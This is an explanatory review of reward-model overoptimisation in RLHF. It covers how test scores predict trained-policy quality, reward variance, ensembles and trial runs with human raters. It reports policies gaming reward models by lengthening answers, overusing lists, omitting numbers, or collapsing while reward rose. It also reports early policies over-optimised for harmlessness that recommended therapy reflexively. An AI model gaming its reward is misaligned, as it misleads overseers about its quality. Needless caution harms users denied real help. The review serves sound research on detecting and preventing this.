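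The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started out better. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the stand-in's score as stopping earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A KL divergence of 10 is therefore extreme for best-of-n but may be modest for reinforcement learning, so a limit set for one method doesn't apply to the other.

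### What later work confirms and revises

Quality does rise and then fall, but how far it falls depends on the stand-in for human judgement. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) repeated the best-of-n experiment with two different stand-ins. Quality hardly fell with the first, but fell for nearly every reward model tested with the second. A developer therefore can't use someone else's stand-in to locate the peak, and human judgement may behave differently from both.

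Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $2M$ answers is no more than about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, and the comparisons can't reveal anything better. This limit is 4.2 standard deviations for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than a quarter. The permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data, since optimising beyond that point risks exploiting errors with no prospect of a real gain.

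This theory treats answers as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to another. So Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest quality that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. When the labels had no noise, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted just as well, so the square root is less certain than the broader finding that returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

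Later studies only partly confirm the advantage of larger reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied repeated rounds of labelling and training, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently beat those with 70 million. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. Policies trained with the larger one did better at maths, science and coding. But on AlignBench, a test of how well answers suit users, the policy trained with the smaller one did clearly better, possibly because the larger reward model had fitted the noise in people's preferences. Gao and colleagues' labels contained no such noise, so their experiment couldn't have shown this effect. For an assistant that gives personal advice, the AlignBench result is probably more relevant.

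Policy size may matter more than the earlier finding suggested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models that reason in writing before they judge. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality but peaked after about 130 training steps. A policy half that size peaked at about 320, and two smaller ones were still near their best when the recording ended. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Still, a training length that was safe for one policy can be too long for a larger one.

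All the experiments that use a stand-in for human raters also leave out the errors that real raters make. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

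## How well test scores predict the model that is trained

A developer choosing among a dozen reward models wants to know whether the one with the best test score will produce the best policy. A test score that reliably predicted this would save a lot of computing. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to test a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, while each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

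Researchers take several reward models, use each to train a policy or choose among a policy's drafts, and correlate the reward models' test scores with the quality of the results. The reported correlations vary widely.

| Experiment | Reward models | How the scores were used | What judged the results | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Best-of-n | A stand-in reward | 0.75 |
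| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | PPO | A stand-in reward | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 votes by users | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | From 0.72 to −0.72, depending on which models are included |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | A cheaper relative of PPO | A stand-in reward | Below 0.4 |

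### Ten reward models with reversed labels

For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, researchers made ten reward models of varying quality by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated one of the ten as the truth and optimised a policy against each of the others, then repeated this until every model had served as the truth. For each policy, they measured how much of the attainable gain it achieved:

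$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The symbols are as before, except that $J$ is average quality according to the stand-in and $\pi^*$ is a policy optimised in the same way against the stand-in itself. If $\pi^*$ raises quality from 2 to 6 and $\hat\pi$ raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 75%.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. Choosing the most accurate reward model gave an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. This measure is 1 if the choice always yields the best policy and 0.5 if it always yields the second best.

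The researchers then changed the test to see what would improve its predictions. Taking the test answers from the policy itself raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO probably needs better answers in the test because it changes the policy more, so the reward model soon has to compare good answers with better ones.

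Using five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the researchers fixed the number of human comparisons instead, and simulated raters who made mistakes, extra answers still helped best-of-n up to a point but made little difference to PPO.

Calibration error barely predicted the results of PPO training, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. But these runs had no KL penalty, so they could not show the main harm from overconfident scores, which is that they weaken that penalty.

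In the earlier bell-curve example, where independent noise is the only error, a reward model's accuracy $a$ determines how much of each gain in score is real:

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

The real share would be 35% at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. In the experiment, some reward models were far from this curve, so their errors were not just noise. All ten reward models came from the same base model and differed mainly in their labels. Reward models from different makers differ in many more ways, so accuracy may predict their results less well.

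### Nine policies judged by users

Frick and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine reward models and had people judge the results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all the answers. For each reward model, the team paired the answer it scored highest on a prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on the nine policies' answers.

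A reward model's accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted how users judged the policy trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used the reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average score. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with users' judgments.

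Nine reward models are too few to distinguish between similar correlations. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the improvement to 0.80 could easily be luck. The team also compared many measures across many categories, and the best of many correlations will look stronger than it is. A single reward model can also change a correlation substantially. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on checkable tasks and the users' scores is 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both.

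The negative result for RewardBench has a similar weakness. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on it, so the differences between their scores were small. The result is a reason to distrust RewardBench for choosing among high-scoring models, but it doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign.

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst on Chatbot Arena's scale, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two. A developer who relied on a good test score could therefore have paid for a training run without users noticing any improvement.

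### Good at choosing drafts, poor at training

The highest correlation in the table comes from the best-of-16 experiment by Malik and colleagues. They used a version of the open model Tulu 3 from before preference training to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

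Several features of the experiment make a high correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and most of the benchmarks, like RewardBench 2 itself, test for definite right answers. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got more of the 16 answers right, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. A test score is therefore probably less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

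For the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. It started with an average benchmark score of 54.1. The 17 fall into three groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu and trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from a different model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |
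| Trained on deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point gap in test scores made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest test score of all 17 and was the best at choosing drafts, but PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

The correlation between test score and policy quality depends on which groups are included. These figures are calculated from the published scores:

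| Reward models included | Correlation for best-of-16 | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 14 without reversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The 9 that match the policy | 0.72 | −0.25 |

As before, the three reward models with reversed labels raise the correlation across all 17. Among the other 14, which a developer might seriously consider, a higher score went with a worse policy after PPO.

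Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the same Llama base model, so differences in later training alone can be enough to cause the mismatch. Malik and colleagues saw the same gap with a weaker KL penalty, but they didn't establish its cause. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe, including its data and settings, to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

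A reward model can improve a policy without sharing its lineage. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model from the InternLM2 family improved a Llama policy by 26 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. However, that policy learned from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be slow to improve a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

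$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt.

Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and their true qualities are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another spreads its scores widely but swaps the middle two.

| | Scores, from best answer to worst | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rate of improvement |
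|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Wide | 1, 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.145 | 0.026 |

The last column uses the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer. Policy-gradient training changes that number in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average. If $q(y)$ is an answer's true quality and $\bar q$ is the policy's average, true quality at first rises at the rate

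$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)$$

Wide improves the policy about 12 times as fast as Narrow, despite its mistake. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$ as the reward variance shrinks. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

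Developers often rescale rewards, and multiplying Narrow's scores by 12 would close the gap in this example. But a reward model may score this policy's answers almost the same while separating other models' answers widely, and one multiplier can't correct both. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

One experiment compared five ordinary reward models with a sixth made from the stand-in reward, using each to train a small policy. The sixth ranked answers exactly as the stand-in did but with smaller gaps between their scores, so it was 100% accurate and had low variance. It improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance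 and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical. The advantage of high variance can be temporary. For roughly the first two passes, training with an ordinary reward model could improve true quality faster than training with the stand-in. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner with the ordinary reward model and could fall.

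The five ordinary reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's answers and other models' answers. The one trained on none of the policy's answers was 76% accurate on other models' answers but only 59% on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. This is a stronger reason to test on the policy's own answers than the mixed result from the ten reward models with reversed labels, which didn't differ in whose answers they were trained on.

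Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rises in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match.

None of this affects best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.02 or by 2. With a perfectly accurate reward model, it always picks the best answer. This is one reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than the results of training.

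### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some have little effect on training. Shang and colleagues classify errors by how they change which answers gain probability.

A reward model's most harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. Scoring a bad answer only a little above average can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because training may get stuck on it before finding anything better.

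An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the score is still below the policy's average. Training makes such an answer less likely, so its exact score hardly matters unless the answer was the best one available.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes can be harmless too, over a limited amount of training. This doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which a bad answer that the policy wrote once in 1,000 times came to dominate, because that example concerned the policy that is best for the reward model, which training may take a long time to reach. The new guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. In one simple case, keeping the policy within 1% of where it should be requires the wrongly scored answers to start with a total probability below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to about one in 24 billion.

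Some errors even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and all the others are worth −1. With correct scores, the average is −0.62, and the push towards each answer is its probability times its lead over that average:

$$\text{best: } 0.01 \times 1.62 \approx 0.016, \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.20 \times 1.42 \approx 0.284$$

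Training therefore favours the mediocre answer, and the policy can stay stuck on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average becomes −0.98. The push towards the best answer is then about 0.020, and the mediocre answer gets a slight push downwards. The error helps only if training continues long enough for the policy to find the best answer.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two formatting rules at once. If one rule was much easier, giving half marks for following a single rule could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Giving marks only when it followed both rules sometimes taught it both. In other cases, half marks worked better.

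Their harm-aware accuracy forgives errors that are probably harmless. For pairs of answers, it is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y_{l,i}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_{w,i}),\; \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of a sample of the policy's own answers to the prompt. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the policy's average is 2, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy marks this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would discourage both answers. If the scores were 2.2 and 2.5, both measures would count an error.

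Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the test answers come from models much weaker than the policy, nearly all of them will score below the policy's average, and almost any reward model will get a high mark. The metric therefore also needs test answers that are about as good as the policy's own.

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and judged the results with a stand-in reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually came closer to the best available gain. Giving less weight to pairs of responses that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently help.

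Even so, every correlation stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 would arise about 18% of the time even if the test had no predictive value. The pattern was similar with a different stand-in, other prompts and a GPT model as judge, so the choice of stand-in probably doesn't explain the weak results.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can get the same test score by different methods, and only one method may keep working during training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement before giving a verdict, and used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B.

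| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdicts with the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy's benchmark results during training | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward kept rising in both runs, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the collapse.

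To check a reward model's reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict, or combine the explanations that human raters had given. Gemini then judged whether the reward model identified the same deciding factor. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better reply is sympathetic while the other is clinical. A reward model picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply's bulleted list is easy to scan. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write more lists without its replies becoming more sympathetic.

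They then counted a verdict as correct only if the reason matched too. Across their reward models, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average benchmark results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

RRM-32B accounts for much of that difference. For the other six reward models, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking reasons still looks useful, especially since it flagged the one reward model that caused a collapse, but its advantage over ordinary accuracy is much less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

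Lai and colleagues' data also include a counterexample. Training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this version still scored slightly higher than the one trained with the original, 59.4 against 59.1. When they rewarded the same model only for a correct verdict with a matching reason, the policy trained with it scored 61.7.

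The check can be wrong, because a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, and Gemini may reject a good reason that differs from its own. It also can't be used on reward models that output only a number and no reasons, so a developer has to use controlled pairs to find their shortcuts.

### Tests for a particular use

A test might predict better if it resembled the reward model's intended job. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for personal preferences. Its 2,830 questions cover the arts, lifestyle and society, and each comes with a list of what a particular user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and another that avoided them.

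The best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. In the main test, the reward models saw no information about the user, so some of their correct choices must reflect what most people would like. Human checkers rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but on questions about society, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30, so a reward model could beat chance without knowing the user's tastes.

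Ma and colleagues report that their test predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO better than earlier tests did. They judged those results against users' personal wishes, which favors a test based on the same kind of wishes. This is a good argument for matching the test to the job, but it doesn't show that the test would predict user satisfaction.

*PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations, which are closer to the request for help with a letter to a sister. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The significance levels imply that only nine reward models were involved, so few that swapping two neighbours in one ranking can produce a difference that large. A program judged the results by how closely they resembled a counsellor's reply, so a wise answer in different words could get a low mark.

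Plotting the length of a policy's answers during training can reveal as much about a reward model as a specialised test. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. When the reward model had seven billion parameters, the reward rose because the policy's answers got longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a reward model of 72 billion.

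### Why the correlations differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which reward models each team compared. A test that easily separates terrible reward models from good ones may be unable to rank the good ones. If the relationship between test score and quality is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, narrowing the range of test scores changes a correlation $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

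where $u$ is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the original spread. A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 if the spread halves and to 0.40 if it falls to a quarter. The high correlation across 113 reward models is therefore compatible with a weak one among the few that a developer would shortlist.

Malik and colleagues' 14 ordinary reward models gave a positive correlation for best-of-16 and a negative one for PPO, so range can't explain everything, and how the scores are used must also matter. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks a limited number of answers from an unchanged policy, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores, how well the reward model suits the policy, and answers that didn't exist at the time of the test.

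How well a test score predicts the trained model's quality also depends on who or what judges that quality. A test of correct answers should predict results on benchmarks of correct answers, and a test built from Chatbot Arena votes should predict later votes on the same site. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on votes was a slightly weaker predictor once they adjusted the users' verdict for style, while accuracy on checkable tasks predicted just as well as before. Accuracy on votes probably predicted the unadjusted verdict partly because both groups of users liked a certain style.

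### What a test score can decide

A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model. Of the three reward models trained on reversed labels, one left the policy's score almost unchanged and one made the policy far worse. A score can also help you choose between reward models for best-of-n if the gap between their scores is large and the test uses drafts from the same policy.

Test scores are better for shortlisting reward models for training than for choosing the best one. A difference of a few points between good candidates is weaker evidence than a mismatch with the policy's lineage, a very poor result in one category, or nearly equal rewards for the policy's own answers. A developer can check all of these before training, but the experiments give no formula for combining them, so choosing from the shortlist still requires trial runs.

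The choice is harder for personal advice. Of these experiments, only Frick and colleagues' had people compare the trained policies, and those people voted right after reading the answers. No one has tested whether a higher test score leads to advice that users are still glad of months later.

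## Trial training runs checked by fresh human judgements

The most direct way to test a shortlisted reward model is to train a policy against it briefly and ask people whether the answers improved. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts. They optimised several policies against the same reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and had raters compare the results with summaries that people had written. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the model tended to predict the opposite of what raters chose.

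### How to run a trial

1. Choose several hundred prompts that played no part in training the reward model or the policy, in roughly the mix that users send.
2. Train the starting policy against the reward model, and save a copy at several KL divergences.
3. Have every saved version, and the starting policy, answer the same prompts.
4. Show raters each version's answer beside the starting policy's, in random order, without the scores or any sign of which policy wrote which.
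5. Calculate how often each version won, counting ties as half. Then calculate the win rate that the reward model predicts for the same pairs, which is the average of $\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{new}}) - r(x,y_{\text{start}})\big)$.
6. Find the KL divergence at which the raters' win rate stops rising while the predicted one continues.

Suppose a trial with 400 comparisons per version gives these invented results:

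| KL divergence | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate with raters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 9 | 70% | 63% |
| 16 | 76% | 62% |
| 25 | 81% | 57% |

Human preference seems to stop rising at a KL divergence of about 9. A developer who tested only the last version would see that it beat the starting policy but wouldn't learn that an earlier version was probably better.

A single training run can supply all the versions of the policy, as copies saved at different points. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty. This takes more compute, but a copy saved partway through a run may score lower than another policy could at the same KL divergence.

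The predicted and actual win rates have to come from the same answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy, and found that the reward model greatly overestimated the improvement. But the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. Using the reward model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations removed a significant part of the gap between predicted and actual improvement.

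Win rates for separate types of prompt are also useful, because training can go too far on one type and not far enough on another. Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

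Stiennon and colleagues made two other checks. Their policies had learned to write longer summaries, so they adjusted for length, which reduced the raters' preference for those summaries by about five percentage points. They also repeated one fixed comparison in most batches of labelling, so that a change in its result would show that the raters' standards had shifted.

### How many comparisons a trial needs

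Near 50%, the standard error of a win rate from $N$ independent comparisons is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. A lead of $g$ over 50% reaches the usual 5% level of significance when

$$N \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{g^2} \approx \frac{0.96}{g^2}$$

so about 400 comparisons distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%, and about 2,400 distinguish 52%. As with accuracy tests, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead takes about twice as many: 780 comparisons for a win rate of 55% and 4,900 for 52%.

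Finding the peak is harder than showing that training helped. In the invented trial, the version at a KL divergence of 9 won 63% of its comparisons and the version at 25 won 57%. With 400 comparisons each, a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Comparing the two versions directly is more efficient. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version at 9 should beat the version at 25 about 56% of the time, and 400 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that.

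Rating new prompts adds more information than adding raters to the same prompts. If two raters agree 72% of the time and neither policy is better overall, three ratings on each of 400 prompts give only as much information as about 640 independent comparisons. One rating on each of 1,200 prompts gives 1,200 independent comparisons.

Good policies are often so close in quality that telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, compared the largest of them with ChatGPT as part of a human evaluation with over 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt. The Llama model won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 2,100 independent comparisons, even though the ties reduce the noise.

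### Cheaper checks

Training can cost more than the raters do. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy. A best-of-n sweep avoids training altogether. The policy writes $N$ drafts for each prompt, and the developer reuses them to estimate quality at every smaller n. Rank the drafts from lowest to highest score, and let $q_{(i)}$ be the true quality of the draft in position $i$. The average quality that best-of-n would return is

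$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_{(i)}$$

where each fraction is the chance that draft $i$ has the highest score among n drafts picked at random. With four drafts and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The formula needs a quality mark for every draft, so it suits a judge model or a stand-in reward. With human raters, it is cheaper to pick one winner for each n and have them compare it with an ordinary draft.

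If quality falls as n grows, the developer has found a fault without any training. A good result is less informative. Each further unit of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many drafts, so a sweep soon needs a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went up to 12,500 drafts for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours and reached a KL divergence of only 8.4. Training can also produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the reward model that was best at choosing drafts barely improved the policy when they used it for PPO.

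Another option is to replace the raters with a second reward model. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to test it. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training. Later the test model's score fell below the training model's, which suggested that the policy was exploiting faults in the training model. They called these experiments inconclusive because both models might have the same faults.

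A second reward model will make a policy look better than it is if it was built on the same base model as the one used to train the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that this is a serious problem. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them chose the best of several drafts, reward models that shared its pretraining scored that draft higher than those that didn't. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different drafts from a set of 16 more than half the time.

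Sharing preference data causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less overoptimisation when they evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when they used a judge model not trained on that data. The model used as a check should therefore have a different base model and different training data from the reward model under test.

A judge model can still be too generous. In *Llama 2*, GPT-4 preferred the latest Llama model to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, while the win rate with human raters was about 52%. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. But a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have expected a clear win where people saw something close to a tie. Judge models are most useful for screening many saved versions, so that raters need to compare only the most promising ones.

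### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. It can supply the reward for training, and disagreement among its members can serve as a warning. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. For $k$ reward models, the third is

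$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
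| Bad, and all five overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement catches the error that one model makes. No rule catches the error that all five make.

The scores also need a common zero before they are combined, because training on comparisons leaves each reward model's zero undetermined for every prompt. Otherwise, the lowest score may come from a model whose zero happens to be low. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

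Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a seven-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

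For PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality considerably. Four or five reward models seemed to be enough.

These results probably flatter ensembles, because the wrong labels were random. Every member of an ensemble can learn the errors that real raters share.

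Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found smaller gains. On summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model gave these win rates over the starting policy:

| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even the five reward models in an ensemble, each with different pretraining, shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which easily avoids getting a number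 wrong.

A simple calculation shows why adding members can't solve this. Suppose each reward model's error is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with variance $s^2$. The mean squared error of the average of $k$ models is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, this is 1.25 for one model, 0.45 for five and 0.26 for 100, and it never falls below 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges on the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias in that average.

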